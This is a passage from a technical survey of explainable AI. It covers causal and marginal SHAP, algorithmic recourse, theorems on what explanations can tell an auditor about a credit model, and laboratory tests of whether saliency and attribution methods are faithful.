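where z is the type of income. The result is 25% with arrears and 25% without. If the bank has not recorded z, its data fit this story and fit equally well a story in which arrears cause the whole difference. To choose between them it needs an identification assumption, for instance that no common cause is missing from the file. More records of the same kind cannot test that assumption.

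Importance for prediction is therefore a poor guide to what is worth changing. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP values with true effects in five small causal models. A variable that the outcome produces can get a high SHAP value even though changing it would not affect the outcome. SHAP can also give a real cause a low value if all its influence passes through another variable that the model also uses, as job loss might if it affected repayment only through income. *FADO* also trained a network on simulated datasets to estimate the effects directly from a table of records. However, where several causal models fit a table equally well, the network can at best return an average of the effects they imply, weighted by how common each model was in the simulations.

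### Causal SHAP

SHAP has to fill in the features it leaves out, and causal SHAP does so by intervention. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value of a coalition as

v(S) = E( f(X) | do(X(S) = x(S)) )

The program sets the known features to the applicant's values, then uses the causal model to update the distribution of the features downstream of them. Features upstream keep their ordinary distribution. The rest of the Shapley formula is unchanged.

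In the earlier arrears example, arrears and job loss always coincide and the model uses only arrears. Under any causal graph, the value is 1/2 for no features, 1 for arrears alone and 1 for both. Only the value for job loss alone depends on the graph.

| Why arrears and job loss coincide | Value of job loss alone | Share of arrears | Share of job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss causes arrears | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
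| Arrears cause job loss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If job loss causes arrears, making someone lose a job also puts them into arrears, and the refusal score rises to 1. If arrears cause job loss, perhaps because an employer checks credit files, taking away someone's job leaves their arrears unchanged, and the average score stays at 1/2. The shares in the first row equal those of conditional SHAP, and the shares in the other two rows equal those of marginal SHAP. The model and the data are identical in all three rows, so a bank and an applicant who disagree about the causal graph will disagree about the explanation, and they cannot use the model or these records to settle the disagreement.

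One variant averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If job loss causes arrears, job loss always comes first, so it gets the whole 1/2 and arrears gets nothing, even though the model never uses job loss. Heskes and colleagues think this variant may suit events with a clear order in time, because people tend to blame the root cause. But they point out that adding an arrow of zero strength to the graph can change the result abruptly.

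Their main example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal SHAP gives similar explanations for both predictions, based mostly on temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Under the assumption that season affects weather, causal SHAP also attributes part of each prediction to season, so its explanations for the two days differ.

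Heskes and colleagues deliberately depart from Janzing and colleagues, who separate the applicant's real job loss from the entry in the model's input and conclude that the marginal version is right. Heskes and colleagues accept that this conclusion follows from the separation, but choose not to separate the two. They object that marginal values leave out root causes that act through other features, and that people do not usually explain things that way. They argue from psychology but did not test the argument on users. Both versions can be correct because they are used for different questions. Causal SHAP is used to find what in the applicant's life led to the refusal.

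The names of these versions are confusing. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses "plain SHAP" for the conditional version and notes that some of the literature uses the same term for a marginal one. "Interventional SHAP", the other name for the marginal version, is also misleading, because causal SHAP is the version that models interventions in the world.

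Few banks could write down a complete causal model of their applicants. Heskes and colleagues ask only for a rough order of groups of features and, for each group, a judgement on whether its features influence one another or share a hidden cause. For the bicycles, the order is the long-term trend, then season, then weather. The judgement about each group matters as much as the order, as the first and third rows of the table show.

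### Making the calculation feasible

Until recently, causal SHAP was also very laborious to compute when the graph was complicated. Each coalition involves its own causal question, and the standard approach was to derive a separate formula for each question, like the one for arrears above, and then train models for its terms.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formulas with one trained causal model. "Do-Shapley" is another name for causal SHAP. Someone supplies the graph, and a program fits an equation to every variable in it. To answer any of the questions, the program fixes the chosen variables, generates artificial cases from the remaining equations and averages the outcome. If the graph and the data together determine the answer to a question, a model that reproduces the data perfectly will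 give that answer, even if its equations differ from the true ones.

They also found a way to skip many of the coalitions. If job loss affects the score only through arrears, then fixing both has the same effect as fixing arrears alone, so the program needs to calculate only one of the two. On random graphs of moderate size, this made the calculation about ten times faster than evaluating every sampled coalition. In a test with 100 features, it only cut the time for one explanation from 26 minutes to 21, which is acceptable for a disputed case but too slow for every refusal letter.

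*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by finding all groups of equivalent coalitions in advance. The number of groups ranges from about the number of features to the number of coalitions, and on graphs learned from 156 real datasets it was often far below the maximum. Once the program has evaluated one coalition from each group, the result is exact except for rounding. Methods that ignored the graph still had errors after twice as many evaluations. Witter and colleagues also proved that checking each feature separately is enough to show whether the data can determine the causal SHAP values. With 20 features, a bank needs only 20 checks, which it can run before training any model.

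These results solve much of the computational problem but not the causal one. Parafita and colleagues tested accuracy on simulated data with known true values, and gave every method the correct graph. Their flexible models came close to the true values, while a linear one did badly. Witter and colleagues had no true graphs for their real datasets, so they learned graphs from the data and treated them as correct. Their tests therefore show how accurately a program computes the values that a given graph implies. Parafita and colleagues say their method is sensitive to errors in the graph, and Witter and colleagues leave that sensitivity to future work. If the graph is wrong, readers may trust an exact value more than they should.

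### Advice that takes consequences into account

For recourse, a causal model can change how much a bank asks of an applicant. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. A lender approves anyone for whom

income + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which gives $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual explanation changes one number and keeps the other fixed. According to this explanation, she would have got the loan with an income of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

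But people who earn more usually save more. Suppose that in her world savings := 0.3 × income + U, where U covers everything else that affects savings. The three steps of a counterfactual calculation then go as follows:

1. Abduction: 30% of her income is $22,500 and she has $25,000, so her own U is $2,500.
2. Action: set her income to $85,000.
3. Prediction: her savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the lender's sum is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

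A raise of $10,000 is enough, compared with $25,000 under the ordinary explanation, because each extra dollar of income counts once as income and another 1.5 times through savings.

The advice depends on the figure of 0.3 being accurate. If she saves only a tenth of the raise, her savings reach $26,000, the sum is $215,000 and the lender refuses her again. The equation also leaves out the months it takes for savings to build up. The cautious target of $100,000 would have worked at either savings rate, as long as her savings did not fall. So a bank that uses the causal calculation gives her a lower target but makes her bear the risk that its equation is wrong.

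Ignoring causes also carries risks, however. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team looking for a better site for a rice paddy. A counterfactual explanation might recommend higher ground with everything else unchanged. But the temperature may fall by about one degree for every 100 metres of height, so the predicted yield at the new site may be no better. Karimi and colleagues prove that following a counterfactual explanation generally produces the described situation only if the changed features do not affect others. Otherwise the person would also have to keep those other features constant, which may be expensive or impossible.

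A causal model can also describe actions more accurately. Borrowing $5,000 from relatives adds to an applicant's savings while she continues to save from her salary, so the program should add the amount and keep the equation that relates savings to salary. An amputation fixes a value regardless of earlier causes, so the program has to remove the equation for that value. Some features, such as a credit score, can change but can't be acted on directly, so useful advice has to name something that changes the score.

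Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on a German credit dataset. For 50 refused applicants, ordinary counterfactuals implied changes that were on average 39% larger, relative to each feature's range, than the causal ones when the lender used a logistic regression, and 65% larger when it used a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary advice amounted to waiting six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less. The causal changes could not have been larger than the ordinary ones, because the causal search covers every action that the ordinary one can recommend and picks the one with the smallest changes. But the size of the difference depends on a graph that they assumed and on linear equations that they fitted to the data. Nobody followed the advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have worked.

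The causal model in these examples covers the inputs to the lender's formula but not whether the applicant will repay. It can therefore be used to find an easier way for her to be accepted that doesn't make her more likely to repay. König and colleagues describe this as the gap between acceptance and improvement. Closing it requires another equation, for repayment, which the lender must also justify.

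### Karimi's thesis

*Position* (Karimi, 2026) argues that the whole field of explainable AI depends on causal models. Researchers disagree over how to judge explanations, and many blame the lack of a correct answer to compare against. Karimi, who earlier co-wrote the recourse paper, replies that the true causal model of the system provides that answer, and that explainable AI is "causality in disguise".

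Karimi sorts explanations by six questions. Two are about data: what explains its distribution, and which factors produced it. Two are about the AI model: how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal parts work. The last two are about single decisions: why the model gave this output, and why the output would have differed for another input. Karimi assigns each pair to one of Pearl's levels (observation, intervention and counterfactual) and defines an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model implies.

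According to the sufficiency theorem, anyone with the true causal model can answer all six questions. The theorem assumes that there is one true model, that no variable causes itself, directly or indirectly, and that every confounder is measured. The proof shows how to calculate each answer, using abduction, action and prediction for single decisions. According to the necessity theorem, anyone whose causal model differs from the true one, even in a single equation or in the distribution of unmeasured influences, will get at least one of the six questions wrong.

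The second theorem is weaker than it sounds. Karimi assumes that any two different causal models produce different answers to at least one of the six questions. A correct answer is by definition the true model's answer, so any other model must produce at least one wrong answer, and the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The conclusion also concerns the six questions taken together. A bank with a mistaken equation for how education affects income fails Karimi's standard, but it can still tell an applicant correctly whether her arrears changed the result.

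Karimi anticipates the charge of circularity and calls the theorems a normative ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which nobody has in practice but which sets the standard that other classifiers approximate. This is a fair defence of having a target, but it does little to show how far an explanation goes wrong when the causal model is only roughly right, as it would be for any user. Karimi lists that among the open research questions. Karimi also acknowledges that the true model is hard to find, since several graphs often fit the same data and hidden common causes can mislead the search, and accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough when the aim is only to spot patterns or biases.

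### Explaining a program without a model of the world

A more serious objection is that four of the six questions are about a computer program, whose owner already knows what causes its outputs. Janzing and colleagues based their case for marginal SHAP on this point in 2019.

One step in the proof of Karimi's necessity theorem assumes that someone without causal information can only estimate from observed data how outputs vary with inputs, and so may be misled by a hidden common cause or by reverse causation. That danger is real when the output is a patient's death, but the assumption fails when the output is a model's score, because a bank can change one input, rerun its model and compare the scores. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) states that a model's inputs always cause its prediction but rarely cause the real attribute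 it predicts.

Karimi's partial answer is that the program is also a causal model, with its layers as the variables and its calculations as the equations. The paper calls work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks a prime example of exact causal discovery. On this reading the thesis is true, since asking why a program gave an output means asking what would have happened under an intervention on the program. But then the causal model comes with the software, so nobody has to assume that confounders are absent or guess which way a causal arrow points. A network may still have billions of parts, too many for a person to follow, so researchers have to summarise them in larger units without misdescribing them.

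The strong form of the thesis, which requires a causal model of the world, therefore holds only for some users. An auditor can rerun the model to check whether changing the entry for gender alters a score, but needs a causal model to find out whether gender affects the score through income or career breaks. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know what the treatment does, and rerunning the pneumonia model could not have shown why asthma patients survived.

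The objection also weakens when single inputs mean nothing to people, as with the pixels of a photograph. Bjøru and colleagues explain image classifiers through concepts that people recognise. Their method needs the classifier, a causal model of how the concepts affect one another, and a way to turn a set of concepts back into an image. Suppose someone asks whether a classifier would have judged a face differently if the person had been older. Hair may turn grey with age, and glasses may become more likely. The causal model determines whether the altered photograph should include these changes, so the explanation of the program again depends on an assumption about the world. Bjøru and colleagues stress that readers have to interpret such an explanation under the same assumptions used to produce it.

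## What theorems say an explanation can tell an auditor

An auditor who can change an entry in a credit file and rerun the model can answer many questions about the model. Banks often disclose less, perhaps only past decisions and the explanation sent with each one. Several theorems establish limits on what anyone could learn from these records. Most of them assume that every explanation is computed exactly, so better software would not remove those limits.

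### Ruling out models

Suppose an auditor knows that a bank's model belongs to some class, such as decision trees that apply at most three tests in a row. When she learns that an applicant scored 0.3, she can rule out every model in the class that gives this applicant another score. If she also receives an explanation of the score, she can rule out models that give the same score but would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the class of models left after it is less complex than the class left after the score alone.

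An explanation must rule out more than a few models to pass the test. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero for practically every applicant. This gradient excludes only the trees with a step exactly at this applicant's values, and the rest can still behave in almost any way that trees of that size can. Repeating the score as its own explanation also fails the test, although it is perfectly faithful.

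The measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. Draw n cases at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the model in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels, and average that agreement over many draws and tosses:

R(F) = E( max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) )

Here F is the class of models, xᵢ is a case and σᵢ is its label, set by a coin toss. If outputs range from −1 to 1, a class that can match any labels has complexity 1. A single fixed model has complexity 0, because its agreements and disagreements with the coin tosses cancel out on average. An informative explanation leaves a class of models that is worse at fitting random labels, so the auditor has learned something about how the model treats other people.

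### Why a gradient may reveal nothing

Suppose a score depends only on income and rises in a straight line from 0 at no income to 1 at £100,000. An applicant with £30,000 scores 0.30, and the gradient there is 0.01 per £1,000. If the auditor knows the model is a straight line, they can work out the whole model from these two numbers.

If the score can differ from the line by up to 0.01, the gradient at £30,000 can reflect a small ripple in the score rather than the slope of the line. A ripple of height 0.01 that repeats about every £6 changes nobody's score by more than 0.01, but it can make the gradient there as high as 10.01 or as low as −9.99 per £1,000.

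The proof for all differentiable models, meaning those with smooth outputs, uses the same freedom. Suppose three random people earn £20,000, £45,000 and £70,000, and the coin tosses label them +1, −1 and +1. Among the curves that give the applicant her known score, we pick one that fits these labels as well as possible. It probably has the wrong gradient at £30,000, but we can correct that by bending the curve only between £29,900 and £30,100. None of the three people has an income in that range, so the bent curve fits their labels just as well. This works for any sample and any labels because the bend can be as narrow as necessary. Learning the gradient therefore leaves the class as flexible as it was before.

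Preventing the repair requires limiting both the steepness and how quickly it changes, so that any bend is spread out enough to affect the neighbours. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods, including anchors. An anchor is a rule such as "income below £35,000 and at least one missed payment", together with the share of people meeting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

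| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable models | Steepness has a known limit and changes gradually |
| Marginal SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | Decision trees of any depth | Depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Differentiable models and trees of any depth | Depth or steepness has a known limit, or no closer input changes the decision |

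Depth matters because it limits how many groups a tree can sort people into. A tree that asks two questions in a row has at most four groups. The applicant's own decision fixes the output for one group and a counterfactual fixes it for another, which leaves two groups instead of three to match the coin tosses. A tree of unlimited depth can always add more groups. For smooth models, the corresponding guarantee is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. An auditor who knows this bound, and both the score and the decision at the counterfactual, can conclude that anyone very close to the counterfactual gets the same decision as the counterfactual.

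SHAP draws on the model's behaviour across the population, but apart from the average score, marginal SHAP values depend only on inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can treat everyone else in any way. SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their curves may jump without limit. It gives the correct height of each curve at the applicant's own values, but the curve can have any height at nearby values.

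If a counterfactual is the closest input with a different decision, every input closer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. That guarantee is informative for all the classes in the table. But practical software usually returns a nearby input without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

An explanation that is uninformative in this sense can still be true. Suppose an applicant is told that an income of £45,000 would have got them the loan. That is true for exactly that income with nothing else changed, but an auditor can't infer from it what would happen at £46,000, or at the same income if the applicant were a year older. Günther and colleagues therefore find it hard to imagine that current local explanations could satisfy rules such as Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. They add that collecting more explanations does not help if each one is uninformative.

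### Questions that attributions cannot answer

An auditor may only want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower one applicant's score, not how the whole model works. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably determine even that.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and either the average score or the score of a reference input. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

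Suppose income is the only input. The attribution for income must then equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If her score is 0.5 and the average is 0.4, the attribution is 0.1. Two models can both produce these numbers even if scores rise with income near her £30,000 in one and fall in the other, because the average also depends on other people's scores. Nobody can therefore tell from the attribution whether a raise would help her. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, provided the class of models includes functions made of a few straight pieces, as the class of ordinary neural networks does.

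They call the result "no better than random guessing" in a precise sense. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin is right about half the time when the score rises with income and about half the time when it falls. Someone who always answers "rises" is right every time in the first case and never in the second. Either way, the two success rates add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test using only the attribution can guarantee a total above 1. Each rate is for the least favourable model of its kind, so a test might still do well on many others.

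In work on cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that a value of zero does not support that conclusion without further assumptions about the model.

The plain gradient does better on one question, because it shows without error whether a small enough change in a feature affects the output. This is consistent with the finding that gradients are uninformative, since a gradient describes the model exactly only very close to the input and may reveal nothing about larger changes.

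For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the question itself. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hospital's watermark on X-rays affects a diagnosis. She varies the pixels of the watermark at random, runs the model each time and concludes that the watermark matters if the output ever moves. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, an effect of size ε must extend over a range of pixel values, so random trials will eventually hit it. For one pixel that varies by up to δ, they put the chance of finding the effect in n runs at

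1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never gives a false alarm. With L = 1, an effect of 1% and a variation of 5%, five runs find the effect 92% of the time. For ten pixels that vary together, a success rate of 90% takes about 20,000 runs. A computer can manage that, but the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is hopeless for a whole image. The auditor also has to know L, or a narrow spike in the output could escape her. The same knowledge would not help her with SHAP, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models with a known limit on steepness.

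### Checking explanations against decisions

The explanations a bank sends its customers may also be wrong. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether outsiders could detect such errors. The auditor might be a regulator or a group of customers who pool their letters. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and its explanation, and cannot choose the cases.

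In this framework, an explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that supposedly reproduces the model's decisions there. Anchors have this form explicitly, and LIME and gradients have it implicitly. SHAP does not, because a SHAP value doesn't specify a region. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share of the people in the region, and the auditor tries to estimate how many explanations are bad.

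To check a rule, the auditor needs other people from the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases she needs grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the fraction of the population in the smallest region. With far fewer cases, any auditing procedure fails at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. If she has enough cases, she can succeed by splitting the sample in two and testing the explanations from one half on the people in the other.

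The region an explanation covers shrinks quickly as features are added. Suppose an explanation covers only people who fall in the same tenth of the population as the applicant on each of ten unrelated features. One person in ten billion would match, so the region probably contains only the applicant. Real features are correlated, so regions contain more people than this, but credit files often have more than ten features.

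An explanation cannot always cover a larger region and stay accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a case where the data lie on three nested spheres of almost equal size, and the model gives one label to the middle sphere and the other to the rest. Any explanation with a flat boundary near a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features, which is less than one case in a billion when there are 20 features.

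Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of customers can never guarantee that a complex model's explanations are accurate. They are more hopeful about anchor explanations on tables with few columns. Even a successful audit shows only that the explanations match the decisions, and matching explanations can still mislead.

### Explanations from an opponent

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use its explanation against it, so it would prefer one she cannot contest.

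Their argument draws on law, philosophy and experiments rather than a theorem. They claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so several explanations can be equally defensible and the bank can choose among them. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals per applicant for a common type of black-box model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression of similar accuracy. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so a reader could not have told from them whether the classifier had learned anything about cancer.

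A model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations look harmless when the model is not. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, consider this risk inherent in all post hoc explanation. An applicant who receives a single letter cannot test the explanation in it. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with consulting a human adviser for years, where the adviser would lose our trust by giving false reasons.

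Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner who can query the model to test the explanations no longer needs them, since she can test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data she chooses. This argument is convincing for explanations that the bank supplies. Explanations that she computes herself can still help her decide where to look first, because she cannot test every combination of features.

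LIME and KernelSHAP need a minimum number of model runs to reliably identify the features that matter. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats both methods as attempts to receive a message over a noisy line. The message is which few features matter, and each run on a partly masked input carries a limited amount of information about it. Finding the right 5 features among 40 means choosing between 658,008 sets, which takes about 19.3 bits. If each run yields at most half a bit, no procedure can do this reliably with fewer than 39 runs, however it analyses the results. Dividing an image into finer patches raises the minimum because there are more sets to choose from. Karakaya and Ercetin also found that the kinds of regression behind LIME and KernelSHAP sometimes failed with numbers of runs at which an ideal procedure would succeed. Their result assumes that a few features account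 for most of the output, and it treats the rest of the model's behaviour as noise.

### Worst cases and trained models

The impossibility theorem concerns the least favourable model, which training may never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained neural networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they checked whether attributions showed if the output was sensitive to the feature and which direction of change would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

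Training therefore did not make SHAP suitable for these two purposes. The tests are not evidence against using it to divide up a score, which is what it was designed to do.

Attributions can also mislead when the model is simple. Bilodeau and colleagues considered curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At the point they examined, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction for between a quarter and half of the curves. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and it also gives a positive result for attributions to whole groups of features.

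The informativeness theorem is less restrictive for trained models. Any real decision tree has a limited depth, and an auditor who knows the limit learns something from SHAP. But the definition distinguishes only between some information and none. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure the amount of information, or say how gradually a model's steepness must change before a gradient becomes useful in practice. They also note that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist, so a model can suit gradient explanations without being crude.

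### Adding the missing guarantee

The provider can also supply the missing information, for example by guaranteeing that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant. A gradient with this guarantee, called a locally stable gradient, is informative for all differentiable models with a known limit on steepness, even though the gradient alone is not.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns such guarantees into plain sentences. In its example, a decision tree trained on German credit records refuses a loan to an applicant without savings. The explanation card tells the applicant that savings of 100 Deutschmarks or more would have been enough to get the loan, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or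 another dependant might. The card also states that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings, are refused for the same reason. Few people would have guessed the condition about the checking account, and an ordinary counterfactual would not have mentioned it. The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it comes with a region of this kind.

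The cards can also show when SHAP values might mislead a reader. In a heart disease model, the SHAP values for age rose with age among patients similar to a given patient, which suggests that the model assigns more risk to older people. But raising that patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk, because the SHAP values of other features also depend on age. The card therefore plots the range of changes in the prediction next to the SHAP values. If the range is wide, a doctor should not assume that the trend in SHAP values shows how the model behaves.

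The bank writes the card, so somebody still has to check it, which is easier when the region is large. If 5% of applicants fall inside the region, one letter in 20 is relevant to the check, and a single approved applicant there is enough to refute the card's claim that everyone in the region will be refused.

### What each kind of access allows

| The auditor has | She can establish | She cannot establish |
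|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Whether approval rates differ between groups | Why they differ |
| Past decisions and explanations | That some explanations are false | That the rest are accurate, unless their regions are large |
| Runs on inputs of her choice | Whether changing an entry changes the output for the cases she tries | That no untested combination of many features matters |
| The model itself | Which inputs it uses and, for a small tree, every boundary between decisions | Why training produced this model |
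| The code and training data as well | Whether the bank computed its explanations competently, and how retraining changes the model | Which of several defensible explanations is the true one |

An auditor who can choose the inputs avoids much of the problem with small regions, because she can check a rule by creating cases inside its region instead of waiting for people who fall in it to apply. But the cases have to be realistic, which requires knowing how the features vary together.

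Access to the model itself helps an auditor most when people can read the model. The exact conditions on the credit card came from a decision tree, whose boundaries a program can list. For a large neural network, the auditor can compute gradients and run as many tests as her resources allow, but she may still be unable to prove a limit on its steepness. Bordt and colleagues warn that even with the code and the data, an auditor may lack the staff and money to examine a system built by a large team.

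Even with all of this access, an auditor still needs the causal assumptions from the previous section. Popoola and Sheppard argue that without those assumptions, no post hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair to different groups.

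## Laboratory tests of whether explanations are faithful

The theorems mostly concern exact explanations and worst-case models, whereas laboratory tests run real software on trained models and check the results. Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare those results with. One solution is to create a case where they know what a faithful explanation should show, for instance by training a model to rely on a mark they added to the images, or by erasing what a model has learned. The other is to leave the model as it is, remove the parts of the input that an explanation identifies as important, and measure how much the output changes.

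### Networks that have learned nothing

An explanation of a trained network should at least differ from an explanation of a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though such networks can only guess on new images.

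Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a model. A doctor who saw the outline of an organ in such a map could easily mistake it for something the network had learned.

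Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the attributions lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the pixels with large attributions stayed mostly the same, so the shape of a bird was still visible after several layers. This is because the method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the reference image, which leaves the input image visible whatever the gradients are.

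A method that fails these checks cannot help anyone debug a model. Passing is weak evidence that a method works, since a map that changed at random would also pass. Whether a method fails may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

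### Planted shortcuts

Four years after the sanity checks, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that the model relied on this shortcut, they checked that adding the mark to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class. They classed a model as normal if no mark moved more than 10% of images.

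Because the researchers knew where the tag was, they could compare each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. On the hand X-rays, four gradient-based methods scored a fairly good 0.65 to 0.81 for the model that relied on the tag, but they also scored 0.46 to 0.61 for a normal model that did not rely on it. On a dog-breed task, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). All four methods did poorly at revealing the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

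These false alarms persist in newer tests. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each. In the first version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second version, half of each did, and the third version had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut. They scored a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar images, but only 79% of the time when watermarks were no longer more common on dogs.

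Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance, whatever the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been a shortcut or noise in training explained 2% to 3%. The highest values came from networks trained on images without watermarks. When the researchers reversed the colour code so that dark pixels got the large numbers, accuracy stayed about the same, but for three of the five methods the watermark now mostly lowered the importance of its area. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods respond mainly to conspicuous parts of the picture.

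However, some of the supposed false alarms may accurately reflect the model. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them, so the watermarks evidently disturbed the output, and a faithful map could highlight them for that reason. Clark and colleagues require important features to carry information about the right answer, which depends on the data as well as the model. Their result is still a problem for developers, who need to distinguish a learned shortcut from a harmless disturbance and can hardly do so from these maps.

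Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, obtained more encouraging results on images. They placed simple shapes on textured backgrounds and tested three gradient-based methods on a standard image network. When the backgrounds gave no clue to the answer, the methods put about 95% of their attribution inside the shape. When the backgrounds did give a clue, the share fell to 50–53%. The attribution maps therefore reflected what the network had learned. Reliance on a background may be easier to see than reliance on one small mark, because a background fills much of the picture.

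Lee and colleagues also built small networks by hand, so they knew every calculation the networks made. All the methods did well when the output was a weighted sum of the inputs. Gradient methods failed when one input cancelled another, just as a normal temperature may not be reassuring if the patient has taken a fever drug. The tests also showed that a popular software library differed from the published method it was supposed to implement, which looking at the explanations alone would not have revealed.

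The text test used a small language model trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. The table shows the average share of attribution that each method assigned to that word.

| Method | Model that reliably obeys the trigger | Less reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
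| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Deleting single words was bound to do well on the reliable model, because one word determined the response. The right-hand column is more worrying, since trained models seldom follow a single rule so strictly. A planted rule is also useful as a standard only if the model follows it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used a benchmark of 86 cases with planted rules. The smallest model followed only 34% of them, so the researchers scored explanations only where a model had followed the rule.

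*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a finer version of the design, which trains a series of classifiers with a coloured block added to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images. As the classifiers rely more on the block, a faithful method should attribute less of their predictions to the real content. This tests whether a method tracks degrees of reliance, which a comparison of two extreme models cannot do.

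### Removing parts of the input

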